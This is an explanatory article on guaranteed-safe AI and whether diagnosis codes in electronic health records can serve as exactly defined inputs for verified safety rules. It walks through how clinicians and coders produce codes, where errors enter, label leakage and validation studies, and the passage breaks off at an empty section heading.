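# Coded Electronic Health Records as Inputs to Guaranteed-Safe AI

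## Why coded health records look suited to guaranteed-safe AI

Guaranteed-safe AI is a family of approaches to AI safety in which a system comes with a mathematical guarantee about its behaviour, not just a history of passing tests. An electronic health record ("the record") is the digital file of a patient's care. Part of it is free text, and much of the rest is codes from fixed lists, each standing for a condition, procedure, drug or test. Software that checks prescriptions or selects patients for follow-up often reads the codes because programs can process them far more easily than prose. Proofs need inputs with exact definitions, which most things in the world lack but the codes in a record seem to have.

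### World model, specification, verifier

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) gave the approach its standard definition, which has three components besides the AI itself. The world model is a mathematical description of how the system's actions affect its surroundings. The safety specification is a mathematical statement of which effects are acceptable. The verifier proves that the system meets the specification relative to the world model, or bounds the probability that it fails to.

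One example is a program that proposes drugs for people with type 2 diabetes. Metformin is a common first choice, but the kidneys clear it from the body, so in patients with poor kidney function it can build up and contribute to lactic acidosis, a dangerous excess of acid in the blood. US labelling rules the drug out when a patient's estimated filtration rate, the usual measure of kidney function, is below 30. A world model for this program would describe how a given dose raises the level of metformin in the blood at each level of kidney function, and how that level affects the risk of acidosis. The specification would cap that risk at a small number. The verifier would have to show that, under the model, no recommendation the program can make would push the risk above the cap.

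A hospital could require only that the program never order metformin when the input contains N18.4, N18.5 or N18.6, the American diagnosis codes for the most advanced stages of chronic kidney disease. This specification covers only the program's inputs and outputs, which are both inside the computer, so it needs no model of kidneys or blood. For a simple program, a verifier can determine conclusively whether the requirement holds. If the programmer had forgotten to check for N18.6, the verifier would return a record containing that code as a counterexample.

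The cap on acidosis is a specification over inputs and outcomes. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that nobody can verify such a specification without a world model, because the outcome happens outside the computer. They consider outcome specifications often more desirable, and they want the world model to cover every future effect relevant to the specification. A narrow specification makes that requirement easy to meet, but it leaves out the patient's body.

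The paper's appendix states the definition in symbols, starting with a set *S* of world states, a set *O* of observations and a set *A* of actions. A policy π, which is the AI's way of acting, takes the history of observations and actions and returns a probability distribution over the next action. A world model *m* takes a state and an action and returns a set of probability distributions over the next observation and the next state. It returns a set so that the modeller can leave open what nobody knows. The specification ψ gives each pair of policy and world model a value between 0 and 1, and the verifier computes or estimates ψ(π, *m*). The system qualifies if the verifier's result lies in some permissible set. The policy receives observations rather than states, and the world model connects the two.

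Any such guarantee is therefore only as reliable as the model *m*. Dalrymple and colleagues calculate that if the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each of *n* steps, a policy proved safe in the model should be safe in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For ten steps with a 1% chance of error at each, this lower bound is about 90%.

The field treats all this as research, not an available product. *The Singapore Consensus* (2025), a list of AI safety research priorities that grew out of a conference with more than 100 participants, includes guaranteed safety by design. It describes formal verification as giving a 100% guarantee "given specified assumptions", but accepts that current methods cannot give strong assurance about the behaviour of the most capable general-purpose models. It also allows for more modest guarantees that cover only some modules of a system,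 and the metformin rule would be one of these.

### The perception gap

Verification gets much harder when the input is a camera image. In *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2016) describe a verifier as taking three inputs: a model of the system, a model of its environment, and the property to prove. It answers yes or no, usually with a counterexample if the answer is no. Their examples come from self-driving cars. In the 2017 version, they ask what the specification would be for a module that distinguishes humans from other objects, but don't answer. In the latest version, they consider a car with automatic emergency braking, whose neural network must detect vehicles and pedestrians in a video stream. To prove such a module correct, someone would first have to define every kind of road user mathematically, and they doubt that anyone can.

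People recognise pedestrians without effort, so it is easy to underrate how hard it is to specify formally what a pedestrian looks like. A car's camera produces a grid of numbers giving the colour of each pixel. To prove that the car brakes for pedestrians, an engineer needs a formula that is true of exactly those grids that show a pedestrian, including one in the rain, one half hidden by a van and one in a carnival costume. Nobody can write that formula. Engineers instead have many images that people have labelled, and this "ground truth" data is often the only specification a learned component gets. Even if a network agrees with every label, a verifier still has no statement about pedestrians to prove. *The Singapore Consensus* makes the same point with the example of a physicist who could write down an algorithm for steering a rocket, but not the one she uses to recognise her own mother.

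The perception gap is the lack of a formal definition linking raw input, such as pixels, to the concepts a specification uses, such as "pedestrian". The latest version of *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* extends the problem to natural language, which includes most of what clinicians write. No formula picks out exactly the clinical notes that mean the patient has advanced kidney disease. A note might mention the disease to rule it out, or because the patient's father had it.

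Seshia and colleagues suggest getting round this problem by specifying the behaviour of the whole system without fully specifying the perception component. For the car, the property becomes keeping a minimum distance from objects of any kind. In the later version, they add that engineers can work backwards from such a property to constraints on what the perception component must deliver. Engineers then don't need to define a pedestrian, though the car still has to locate the objects around it.

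### Starting from symbols

Health records suggest another way to avoid the gap between raw input and concepts. The proposal examined here is to give the system symbolic input, meaning input already expressed in discrete, defined terms. The system would then have nothing to recognise. If the specification mentions N18.4, for example, a comparison of five characters determines whether the record contains that code. Because the input would already consist of concepts, the gap might never arise.

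*Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* attributes the traditional successes of formal verification, such as device drivers and the protocols that keep a computer's memory caches consistent, to well-defined interfaces. The environment can affect these systems only through the interface. A program that reads only codes has this kind of interface. The paper contrasts such systems with a car in traffic, where it may be impossible even to list the relevant variables.

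The proposal also fits what advocates of guaranteed-safe AI say about its scope. Nora Ammann, a co-author of the 2024 paper, argues in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that the approach works best in domains with a solid scientific understanding and without chaotic dynamics, such as electrical grids and supply chains. She doubts that it suits chatbots, because natural language is too open a domain to specify safety in. By that standard, a list of codes is a promising input, unlike a clinical note. But she also expects trouble wherever the result depends on what individual people do, in ways that don't average out over large numbers. This is common in medicine, so recording it in a closed vocabulary doesn't make it a closed domain. One critic, commenting under her post, complains that advocates retreat to well-understood closed domains when arguing that the approach is feasible,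 but return to the dangers of AI in general when arguing that it is important.

Steve Omohundro, another co-author, describes in the same discussion a case where symbolic input seems fully adequate. He imagines a gatekeeper between an AI and a machine that synthesises DNA. A biosafety board draws up a list of permitted sequences, and the gatekeeper refuses everything else. The proof has to cover only the comparison with the list, not whether the sequences are harmless. This case is favourable because the letters of the sequence determine what the machine will make. A diagnosis code doesn't determine the patient's condition in this way, since somebody assigns it to a person who already has the illness or doesn't.

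Using codes this way would also be narrower in scope than the medical example in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. Dalrymple and colleagues sketch a diagnosis agent that reads clinical notes, interprets medical images and recommends treatment, with a model of the human body as its world model. Such an agent would face the perception gap in both the notes and the images, whereas a system that starts from codes would leave the interpretation of both to someone else.

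### What a record holds

A health record contains free-text notes, coded entries, orders, test results and billing data. It also contains the problem list, which clinicians keep for their own use to track the patient's current conditions, separately from the codes on a bill. The coded entries use several code systems with different purposes, six of which matter most in the United States.

| Code system | Covers | Example | Who normally enters it |
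|---|---|---|---|
| ICD-10-CM | Diagnoses, in all care settings | E11.9: type 2 diabetes without complications | The clinician in an office; a coder in a hospital |
| ICD-10-PCS | Procedures on hospital inpatients | 0DTJ4ZZ: removal of the whole appendix by keyhole surgery | A hospital coder |
| CPT | Services and procedures that clinicians bill for | 44970: keyhole removal of the appendix | The clinician, or a coder working for the practice |
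| SNOMED CT | Clinical findings, disorders, procedures and much else | 44054006: type 2 diabetes | The clinician, by choosing a term for the problem list |
| LOINC | Laboratory tests and other measurements | 4548-4: haemoglobin A1c in blood | Laboratory software, using a mapping that staff set up |
| RxNorm | Drugs | 6809: metformin | Software, when the prescriber picks a drug from a menu |

A coder turns a clinician's documentation into codes, though software now does part of this work. Coders mostly work without seeing the patient, and their conventions vary with the setting.

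Some of these codes look logically designed. The seven characters in 0DTJ4ZZ stand, in order, for surgery, the digestive system, removal of a whole body part, the appendix, an approach through the skin with an endoscope, no device left behind, and no further qualifier. SNOMED CT goes further. Its maintainers define many of its concepts in a formal logic, so a program can deduce that the code for type 2 diabetes implies the more general code for diabetes. This is something like the definition that "pedestrian" lacks, but it only relates codes to other codes and gives no procedure for deciding whether a patient has diabetes.

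The table also shows that one event can have several codes. An appendix operation may appear as 0DTJ4ZZ on the hospital's bill and as 44970 on the surgeon's. A case of diabetes may appear as 44054006 on the problem list and as E11.9 on a claim, but only E11.9 also indicates that there are no complications. Different people may have entered the two codes for different readers. The LOINC code 4548-4, by contrast, identifies a test, and the result, perhaps 7.8%, is recorded beside it as a number that an instrument produced.

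### Measuring whether codes are right

Researchers check codes against a reference standard, usually a review of the patient's full chart, and report the agreement as three numbers. Suppose 100 patients attend a clinic, 20 of them have advanced kidney disease, and the patients are coded as follows.

| | Has the disease | Does not have it | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Carries the code | 15 | 4 | 19 |
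| Does not carry the code | 5 | 76 | 81 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

Sensitivity is the share of patients with the condition who carry its code, here 15 of 20 (75%). Specificity is the share of patients without the condition who do not carry the code, here 76 of 80 (95%). Positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of patients carrying the code who have the condition, here 15 of 19 (about 79%).

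PPV depends heavily on how common the condition is. If a second clinic also has 20 cases, but among 1,000 patients, and sensitivity and specificity are unchanged, then 15 patients with the disease and 49 of the 980 without it have the code. The PPV drops to 23%, even though the second clinic codes just as carefully. Sensitivity matters most for a rule that withholds a drug from patients with a code, because such a rule fails mainly when codes are missing. If a rule instead starts a treatment because of a code, false codes cause its errors, so PPV is more relevant. Measured values differ a great deal between conditions.

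In the first clinic, the metformin program can follow its proven rule for all 100 patients, and five of them might still receive a drug that their kidneys cannot clear. This can happen without any error by the verifier because, in the notation of Dalrymple and colleagues, the rule concerns observations, while the harm depends on the patients' actual state. Using a coded record as symbolic input means treating the observation as if it were the state, and whether that is justified depends on how the code was produced. This raises the questions of whether a code records the patient's condition or what someone wrote about it, and whether the difference matters to a proof.

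## How a patient's condition becomes a code

Several people handle a diagnosis before a program can read it as a code, and each of them works mainly from what somebody else said or wrote. In *Measuring Diagnoses*, O'Malley, Cook and colleagues (2005) traced the route through an American hospital stay and listed the errors that can enter at each step. They treat coding as measurement, with the patient's disease as the true value and the code as the observed one. Dalrymple and colleagues separate states from observations in much the same way, though in coding a chain of people produces the observation.

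In a hypothetical case, a 68-year-old woman comes to an emergency department short of breath. The physician suspects a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot blocking an artery in the lung.

### From symptoms to a diagnosis

The chain starts with a conversation that reduces everything the woman feels and remembers to a few lines of history in the notes. She describes her breathlessness but not last week's sore calf, which seems unrelated to her, and the physician, who has a full waiting room, doesn't ask. Most of these clots form in the veins of the leg, so the calf would have been a useful clue. O'Malley and colleagues begin their list of errors with losses like this, which occur when patients report only some of their symptoms, or when clinicians ask the wrong questions or misunderstand the answers.

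The history then guides the choice of tests. The usual test for a pulmonary embolism is a CT scan with a contrast dye, but the woman's blood tests show a kidney filtration rate of 24, about the same as in her results from the previous two years, so the physician is reluctant to inject the dye. The hospital instead does a scan that compares air flow and blood flow in the lungs, which often gives a probability rather than a clear yes or no. Her result is "intermediate". The information a hospital gets from testing depends on which tests exist, which it can offer that night and how well the clinician interprets them. Imaging can usually show whether a patient has a pulmonary embolism. But when O'Malley and colleagues wrote, no blood test or scan could confirm a transient ischaemic attack, a brief interruption of blood flow to the brain. In the studies they cite, clinicians' overall agreement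 on that diagnosis was only 57%.

Next the physician reaches a diagnosis and writes it down. The woman spends two days in hospital on a blood thinner and goes home with a discharge summary that gives her diagnosis as "probable pulmonary embolism". This reduces her symptoms, the scan and the physician's sense of how strong the evidence was to three words. Wording also varies between physicians. O'Malley and colleagues observe that a single condition often has five to ten synonyms. Two physicians might correctly describe the same stroke as an "intracerebral hemorrhage" and a "cerebrovascular accident", and a coder would give the two phrases different codes.

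Physicians also leave things out. Nobody treated the woman's kidneys during her stay, so the summary doesn't mention them. O'Malley and colleagues cite a 1985 study of 1,829 veterans' hospital records in which omissions accounted for more than 40% of physicians' errors. A tentative diagnosis can also stay in the record long after the doubt has been resolved. *Limitations of pulmonary embolism ICD-10 codes in emergency department administrative data* (Burles, Innes and colleagues, 2017) describes how this happens at a change of shift. One physician writes "?PE" before the test results arrive and hands the patient over to a colleague, who may never correct the entry.

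### What the coder reads and selects

After discharge, the record goes to a coder, who reads the notes, reports and summary and turns them into an ordered list of codes. The principal diagnosis comes first, which for a hospital stay is the condition found, after study, to be the main reason for the admission. Software called a grouper then uses the list to assign the stay to a payment category. A coder can miss a page, choose a general code where a specific one exists, or put the codes in the wrong order. O'Malley and colleagues cite an experiment in which 11 experienced coders reviewed 471 records, knowing that someone would re-evaluate their work. They still differed in at least one field for more than half of the records.

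Federal law requires American coders to follow the *ICD-10-CM Official Guidelines for Coding and Reporting FY 2027* (2026), the edition in force since 1 October 2026. The guidelines are published by CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older people, and NCHS, the federal centre for health statistics. Under one of the general rules, coders assign a diagnosis code based on the provider's statement that the condition exists, which "is sufficient", and not on the clinical criteria behind that statement. "Provider" here means the practitioner legally accountable for the diagnosis.

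If the woman's physician had written "chronic kidney disease, stage 4", the coder would have assigned N18.4 without checking the filtration rates. Because the physician did not, two years of low results produce no code. CMS and NCHS tell hospital coders not to code an abnormal laboratory result unless the provider has indicated its clinical significance. Nothing in the codes from this stay would stop the metformin program described earlier.

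The rule is reasonable for its purpose, because an abnormal number can have several explanations and a coder is in no position to choose between them. But under this rule, N18.4 means exactly that an accountable practitioner stated in the record that the patient has stage 4 kidney disease. The code relates to the patient's kidneys through that practitioner's judgement, which the code list doesn't define.

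This rule has exceptions. Coders may take a few items, such as body mass index or the stage of a pressure ulcer, from a dietitian's or nurse's notes, although the related diagnosis, such as obesity, must still come from the provider. Coders must also sometimes record a connection that nobody wrote down. When the code list joins two conditions by the word "with", coders must assume that one caused the other unless the conditions are clearly documented as unrelated or another guideline requires an explicit link. For example, if a physician lists diabetes and chronic kidney disease separately without mentioning a cause, the coder assigns E11.22, type 2 diabetes with diabetic chronic kidney disease.

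When the documentation is unclear or contradictory, the coder is supposed to send the physician a question, called a query. The woman's case would justify one, since her kidney results were abnormal and changed the choice of scan. If the physician replies that she has stage 4 disease and adds this to the record, the coder can assign N18.4. As O'Malley and colleagues point out, a query can repair an omission only if the coder notices that something is missing and persists until the physician answers. A query can also lead the physician to make a new clinical statement because a code is needed, perhaps days after the patient went home. This departs from the usual assumption, described by the sociologist Stanley Raffel in *Records as Phenomena*, that events produce records and not the other way around. Hospitals also have a financial reason to send queries, because codes affect payment.

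### One code with two meanings

The woman's diagnosis was only "probable", and how the coder records it depends on where she received care. For a hospital inpatient, CMS and NCHS require coders to code a diagnosis that is "probable", "suspected", "likely" or "still to be ruled out" at discharge "as if it existed". For outpatients they forbid this, and the coder must record only what is certain, such as a symptom or an abnormal test result. An emergency visit that doesn't lead to admission counts as outpatient care.

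| Physician's final wording | Codes for an inpatient | Codes for an emergency visit without admission |
|---|---|---|
| Pulmonary embolism | I26.99 (pulmonary embolism) | I26.99 |
| Probable pulmonary embolism, shortness of breath | I26.99 | R06.02 (shortness of breath) |
| Either pneumonia or pulmonary embolism, shortness of breath | J18.9 (pneumonia) and I26.99 | R06.02 |

The last row follows from a guideline for the rare cases in which a physician leaves open which of two diagnoses is correct. Coders enter both as if the physician had confirmed them, so the codes show two diseases when the physician thought the patient had one or the other.

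The guidelines explain that the inpatient convention exists because the tests, observation and first treatment for a suspected embolism closely match those for an established one. I26.99 is therefore a fair record of what the hospital did, but it is ambiguous about whether the woman has an embolism. On an outpatient claim the code means that a physician stated the diagnosis without reservation, while on an inpatient claim it can also mean that a physician still suspected it at discharge.

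A program could read the care setting along with the code. This would help with outpatients but not with inpatients, whose code is the same whether the diagnosis was confirmed or only "probable". Oestrogen raises the risk of clots, so a rule might withhold it from anyone whose record contains I26.99. The rule would apply to an inpatient whose embolism was never confirmed, but not to a woman who went home from the emergency department with the same suspected diagnosis. A verifier would not flag the rule in either case.

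For scan reports, the outpatient rules are instead the more permissive ones. If a patient comes to an outpatient department only for a scan, and the interpreting physician's final report confirms an embolism, the coder may code it from the report. For an inpatient, the coder must wait until the provider responsible for the patient's care says that the finding matters.

Canadian coders may put a "Q" in front of a code to mark a diagnosis as a query, meaning that it is in doubt. Burles and colleagues studied how coders handled suspected pulmonary embolism (PE) in four Calgary emergency departments. Among patients whose physicians had written something like "query PE" or "rule out PE", and whose tests had not confirmed the suspicion, about a third received an embolism code without the prefix. The other two thirds received codes for symptoms such as chest pain. Similar phrases thus led to different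 codes within one city's hospitals. They recommend clearer instructions on when to use the prefix.

### Short visits, pick lists and copied entries

A physician's office may have no coder. The physician ends the visit by typing a few letters into a search box and picking an entry from the list that appears. The software accepts a vague code near the top as readily as an exact one further down, and a physician with another patient waiting may pick the vague one. *Accuracy and Usability of Emergency Department Diagnostic Codes*, which covers four public hospitals in Tasmania where clinicians choose the codes themselves, notes that coding doesn't take priority over good care.

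The words beside a code can also differ from the code's official meaning. *Sixteen years of ICPC use in Norwegian primary care* examined 1.5 million entries made with ICPC, a code system for general practice. The diagnosis text didn't match the code's own text in 54% of them, ranging from 7% to 82% between practices. Many of these mismatches may be harmless rewording or extra detail rather than errors. But they suggest that some physicians treated the code as a label for the software and recorded what they meant in the text, which a program that reads only codes would ignore.

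Professional coders face time limits as well. In Alberta, they had 30 minutes for each chart when the province adopted a new version of the code list. *Implementation of ICD-10 in Canada* (Walker, Hennessy and colleagues, 2012) reports that coders there were told to concentrate on common conditions such as diabetes, hypertension and heart disease. Minor conditions became less likely to be coded, even when the physician had documented them. A missing code in such a record may mean only that the coder ran out of time.

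Copying saves time, but it can make old diagnoses look current. A year after her stay, the woman's embolism belongs under Z86.711, the code for a personal history of pulmonary embolism. If a physician copies "pulmonary embolism" from the old summary into a new note, a coder may mistake it for a second clot. CMS and NCHS acknowledge that some providers list resolved conditions in their final diagnoses. They instruct coders to leave these out when they have no bearing on the current stay, but the coder must first recognise them. A code can also stay the same while the disease progresses. *A software package for efficient patient trajectory analysis* reports that a bladder cancer project found patients who were receiving therapy for advanced cancer while their records still carried a code for an early stage.

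### Billing codes and the problem list

A billing code applies to one visit or stay, while an entry on the problem list stays on the patient's record until somebody removes it. The official guidelines cover the codes on the bill but not when a clinician should add a problem to the list or remove one, so the bill and the list can differ for long periods without anyone having broken a rule. The woman's family doctor might add stage 4 kidney disease to the list as soon as the results arrive. The same doctor might leave the embolism off after a later scan shows no sign of it, although its code, I26.99, remains on the hospital's bill.

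The problem list looks like a better input than billing codes for a rule about a patient's current conditions, because it serves treatment and because SNOMED CT can mark a condition as suspected. But the list depends on somebody maintaining it. A busy clinic may add problems and never clear them, or leave a diagnosis in the notes without adding it to the list. For billing codes, a trained person reviews the documentation afresh each time, at least for hospital stays.

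### When the codes arrive

Hospital coders usually code a stay after the patient has left. A program that checked the billing codes during the woman's two-day stay would probably have found no final code for her lungs or kidneys, whatever their condition, because nobody had coded the stay yet.

Researchers who build prediction models often overlook that diagnosis codes summarize an admission after the fact. Ramadan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage*, tested how much this matters using records of 422,534 admissions to a Boston hospital, 2% of which ended in death. They trained three standard models to predict death in hospital using only the diagnosis codes from the same admission. The best scored 0.976 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking of patients by risk, which was higher than published models that also used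 many other parts of the record. The codes for cardiac arrest, brain death and palliative care were among the strongest predictors. Predicting an outcome from information recorded after it happened is an error known as label leakage.

Ramadan and colleagues then reviewed 100 frequently cited prediction studies based on this database and its predecessor. Of the 92 that predicted something within the same admission, 37 used that admission's diagnosis codes as inputs, even though the documentation of both databases warns against it. The researchers acknowledge that their review can't show how common the mistake is with other hospitals' data, but they suspect it is at least as common there.

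In one of their models, the code for a superficial injury to the cornea also ranked 17th among the most important inputs, though such an injury has little to do with dying. They guess that clinicians bother to document a scratched eye when a patient is otherwise stable, so the code signals a low risk of death. If they are right, the code reflects what clinicians pay attention to as well as the injury itself.

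American hospital claims carry a flag for whether each condition was present on admission, but the flag doesn't show when anyone knew about the condition. Coders add it after they have assigned the codes, and CMS and NCHS set no deadline by which a provider must have identified the condition. If a physician suspects an embolism on arrival and confirms it on the third day, the flag is "yes". A chronic disease also gets a "yes", even if a physician first diagnoses it during the stay. A program that treated flagged conditions as known on admission would therefore use information that the staff didn't have on the first day.

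Ramadan and colleagues recommend using only data that the record system had already stored at the moment of prediction. Time-stamped problem lists can qualify, and so can codes from earlier admissions if nobody has since edited them in a dispute with an insurer. Codes from an earlier stay still describe chronic illnesses such as diabetes, but they can't show an embolism that began this morning. A safety rule therefore has usable codes mainly for conditions that began well before the program runs.

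Outpatient codes can be recorded too early as well as too late. *Unveiling the gap in heart failure*, which used Brazilian public health records, discarded all data from the 12 months before a patient's first heart-failure code, because codes from that period might reflect an investigation that had already begun. *Explainable Machine Learning for Head and Neck Cancer Risk Stratification* removed four codes of this kind, including those for a lump and difficulty swallowing, and the best model's score for ranking patients by risk fell from 0.916 to 0.882. The model kept most of its performance, so the effect of this kind of leakage can be modest.

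### When the code list changes

The list of codes changes every year. The version in force since 1 October 2026 adds 190 diagnosis codes and deletes 30, for a total of 74,879 according to Unbound Medicine's *About ICD-10-CM Coding Guide*. One deleted code, Z68.1, covered adults with a body mass index of 19.9 or less. Two codes replace it, according to Revenue Cycle Advisor's *FY 2027 ICD-10 code sets released*: Z68.18, for an index of 18.4 or less, and Z68.19, for 18.5 to 19.9.

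Suppose a hospital had a proven rule requiring a dose check for every patient with Z68.1. The proof would remain valid after the change because it concerns the rule as written, but the rule would not fire for any newly coded patient unless it also accepted longer codes that begin with the same characters. Someone would have to make a clinical decision about which of the new codes the rule should cover. The old code couldn't represent the usual threshold for underweight, a BMI of 18.5.

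Larger changes are harder to repair. ICD-9, the previous version of the list, put diabetes under the single heading 250, and ICD-10 spreads it over five, E10 to E14. Many codes have no exact counterpart in the other version. Canada's provinces switched at different times from 2001 onwards, so Walker and colleagues could compare records from before and after. The average number of diagnoses per hospital visit fell in four of the nine provinces they studied and stayed about level in the other five. The researchers suspect that coders needed more time per chart while they learned the new system. They also suspect that practice had changed, because the averages didn't recover afterwards.

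Recorded rates of the more serious conditions changed less after the switch. Walker and colleagues measured the share of patients with at least one of 17 conditions that researchers commonly use to summarise how ill someone is. In most provinces the share changed by about two percentage points or less, but in New Brunswick it fell from 34.9% in the year before the switch to 30.8% in the year after. A rule tuned on the older records would have been applied to a population that appeared healthier in the new ones.

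### Records written for other purposes

In *Studies in Ethnomethodology* (1967), Harold Garfinkel explained why patient records disappoint outsiders. He and Egon Bittner had tried to learn from a psychiatric outpatient clinic's paper files how its staff chose which applicants to treat, but much of what they needed was missing or too vague to use. The resulting chapter, "Good organizational reasons for 'bad' clinic records", argues that these problems came mainly from how the clinic worked rather than from carelessness, and that stricter forms would not have fixed them.

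Part of the argument is that staff know how much time a note takes today but not whether anyone will ever need it, so they record what their own work requires. The other part is about readers. Garfinkel contrasts an actuarial record, which any competent stranger can read in a standard way, with what he calls a record of a therapeutic contract. Staff write the second kind for colleagues who already know the clinic and its patients, and who may one day have to show that the clinic dealt with a patient properly. Brief, ambiguous entries work well for these colleagues, who can fill in the rest, but a stranger who reads the same folder as a table of facts will find many gaps.

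Trained coders in modern hospitals assign uniform codes from a published rulebook, but they start from notes of the kind that Garfinkel described. The next physician on the shift understands "?PE", but problems arise when a coder has to turn it into a table entry. The inpatient convention for "probable" diagnoses is itself a good organisational reason for a bad record, because it suits billing but misleads anyone who wants to know whether the patient had a clot.

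Johan van der Lei concluded in *Use and Abuse of Computer-Stored Medical Records* (1991) that data should be used only for the purpose for which they were collected. Applied literally, this rule would keep billing codes out of every clinical safety system and end most research on hospital data. O'Malley and colleagues are less strict. They credit diagnosis codes with great benefits to research and policy, and ask users to judge whether a code is accurate enough for their purpose. They consider codes most reliable when the disease has a clear definition and observable signs, the physician and coder are experienced, the coder has all the information, and the code is not new.

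Also in 1991, Rector, Nolan and Kay argued in *Foundations for an Electronic Medical Record* that a medical record should above all be faithful to what clinicians heard, saw and thought. The woman's discharge summary meets that standard because it records her physician's belief that an embolism was probable, but her billing code doesn't meet it because it omits "probable".

The milder position seems more defensible, since a code collected for billing can still agree closely with the patient's condition. But under that position, whoever reuses the code has to show that it does. A hospital that wants to base a drug rule on N18.4 would have to find out how many of its patients with failing kidneys carry that code.

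## How often codes match the patient's condition

To find that out, the hospital would run a validation study and fill in a table like the one for the imaginary clinic with 100 patients. The easiest way is to start from the codes, by pulling the charts of, say, 200 patients who have the code for a disease and counting how many have the disease. This gives a PPV but no information about the patients the coders missed. To measure sensitivity, researchers have to find people with the disease without relying on the code, and if the disease is rare they may have to review many charts. That is probably why published studies report PPV more often than sensitivity.

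The Calgary study of pulmonary embolism measured both wrong codes and missed cases. Between July 2013 and January 2015, 479,937 patients visited the four emergency departments, and 1,453 of them received an embolism code. Burles and colleagues judged 257 of these codes wrong, leaving 1,196 correct codes and a PPV of 82.3%. Most of the wrong codes came from "query" and "rule out" notes. To find missed cases, they searched the physicians' written discharge diagnoses for words such as "PE" and "embolism", and found another 117 patients. Sensitivity was therefore 1,196 out of 1,313, or 91.1%. Of the missed patients, 33 had no diagnosis code at all. Another 20 had a code for a vascular complication of a procedure. That code may fairly describe a clot after surgery, but a rule that checks only for embolism codes would miss these patients.

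The 99.9% specificity in Calgary is less impressive than it sounds, because 257 false codes hardly affect a percentage calculated over nearly half a million patients without an embolism. Specificity would have been 100% if the coders had never used the code.

### What 280 studies found

Campbell, Tyler and colleagues (2026), in *Accuracy of administrative data in ascertaining health conditions*, collected 280 validation studies of diagnosis codes across the whole range of diseases. They report each measure as an interquartile range, the span containing the middle half of the studies' results.

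| Measure | Middle half of results | Share of studies reporting it |
|---|---:|---:|
| Sensitivity | 44.0–91.4% | 69.6% |
| Specificity | 90.0–99.6% | 58.6% |
| PPV | 59.4–91.1% | 89.3% |

In a quarter of the studies that measured sensitivity, the codes missed at least 56% of patients with the disease. The true spread is wider than the table shows, because the reviewers used the median when a study reported several values for the same measure.

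Campbell and colleagues chose not to pool the results into one average. Pooling makes sense when studies measure roughly the same quantity, but these studies differed in disease, database, reference standard and reported measures. An average sensitivity across breast cancer and obesity would not describe either condition. Differences in how common each disease was would also distort an average PPV.

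Sensitivity varied a great deal even within single chapters of the code list, which group diseases by body system or type.

| Chapter | Middle half of sensitivity results | Studies |
|---|---:|---:|
| Endocrine, nutritional and metabolic diseases | 18.4–93.6% | 7 |
| Infectious and parasitic diseases | 29.0–82.5% | 18 |
| Digestive diseases | 37.0–96.0% | 13 |
| Cancers and other tumours | 70.4–99.9% | 21 |
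| Eye diseases | 88.5–100% | 3 |

Diabetes is in the first of these chapters, which has only seven studies, too few to show how often codes at a particular hospital will match the patient's condition. Cancer codes look more dependable, perhaps because a laboratory usually examines a tissue sample before anyone records the diagnosis.

The evidence is also old and comes from few places. All but two of the studies come from high-income countries, and 72% come from the United States, Canada or Australia. More than half tested hospital records, while only five tested records from primary care, where clinicians manage most chronic disease. The studies most often covered the years 2005 to 2013, and 41% tested only ICD-9, which American hospitals stopped using in 2015. Campbell and colleagues rate the accuracy of codes as moderate to high for identifying people who have a disease, and high to very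 high for identifying people who don't. They still recommend that anyone who wants to use a code find or carry out a validation study for that condition.

### Heart attacks, strokes and sepsis

Codes for heart attack are generally accurate. *Validity of Myocardial Infarction Diagnoses in Administrative Databases* (McCormick, Lacaille and colleagues, 2014) reviewed 30 studies published between 1984 and 2010. PPV was 93% or higher in 15 of the 29 studies that reported it, and sensitivity was at least 86% in half of the 12 that did. Death certificates were much less accurate. When researchers counted only definite heart attacks, fewer than 60% of the certificates that listed heart attack as the cause of death were correct. Many people die with no clinician present, so whoever fills in the certificate has little information about the cause.

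Specific stroke codes are more accurate than broad ones. *Validity of Diagnostic Codes for Acute Stroke in Administrative Databases* (McCormick, Bhole and colleagues, 2015) reviewed 77 studies published from 1976 to 2015. In at least half of the relevant studies, positive predictive value (PPV), the share of patients with a code who had the condition, was at least 93% for bleeding around the brain, 89% for bleeding within it and 82% for strokes caused by a blocked artery. Researchers often use the whole family of cerebrovascular codes instead, including codes for the late effects of old strokes. In most studies, no more than 68% of patients with a code from that family had had an acute stroke.

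Codes are much less reliable for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection that damages the organs. *Validity of administrative data in recording sepsis* (Jolley, Sawka and colleagues, 2015) reviewed 12 studies, published between 1998 and 2014, that tested 38 definitions of sepsis built from more than 130 codes. PPV ranged from 5.6% to 100%, with a median of 50%, and median sensitivity was 42.4%.

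Much of this range comes from the choice of definition. In one of the 12 studies, Iwashyna and colleagues (2014) applied three definitions to the same American hospital charts from 2009 and 2010.

| Codes that count as sepsis | Sensitivity | PPV |
|---|---:|---:|
| Severe sepsis or septic shock only | 9.3% | 100% |
| Those two, or a code from a short list, mainly for septicaemia, plus one for organ failure | 16.8% | 97.6% |
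| Those two, or any of a long list of infection codes plus one for organ failure | 50.3% | 70.7% |

The patients and their codes are the same in all three rows. A researcher who wants to study only people who certainly had sepsis might choose the first definition. A rule meant to protect patients with sepsis would have to use the third, which still misses half of them.

The lowest PPV, 5.6%, comes from Swedish intensive care records of the 1990s. The reference standard was a group of 45 patients who had joined clinical trials for sepsis. Patients who had sepsis but hadn't joined a trial apparently counted as errors, so the figure is poor evidence about the coding.

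Heart attack and sepsis differ roughly as O'Malley and colleagues would predict. A heart attack usually shows up on an electrocardiogram and raises the blood level of troponin, a protein from damaged heart muscle. Sepsis has no such test, can be hard for physicians to tell from other causes of widespread inflammation, and had no agreed clinical definition until 1992. Campbell and colleagues mention a similar contrast in psychiatry, where an earlier review found lower PPVs for depression and anxiety than for psychotic disorders.

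### When two coders read the same chart

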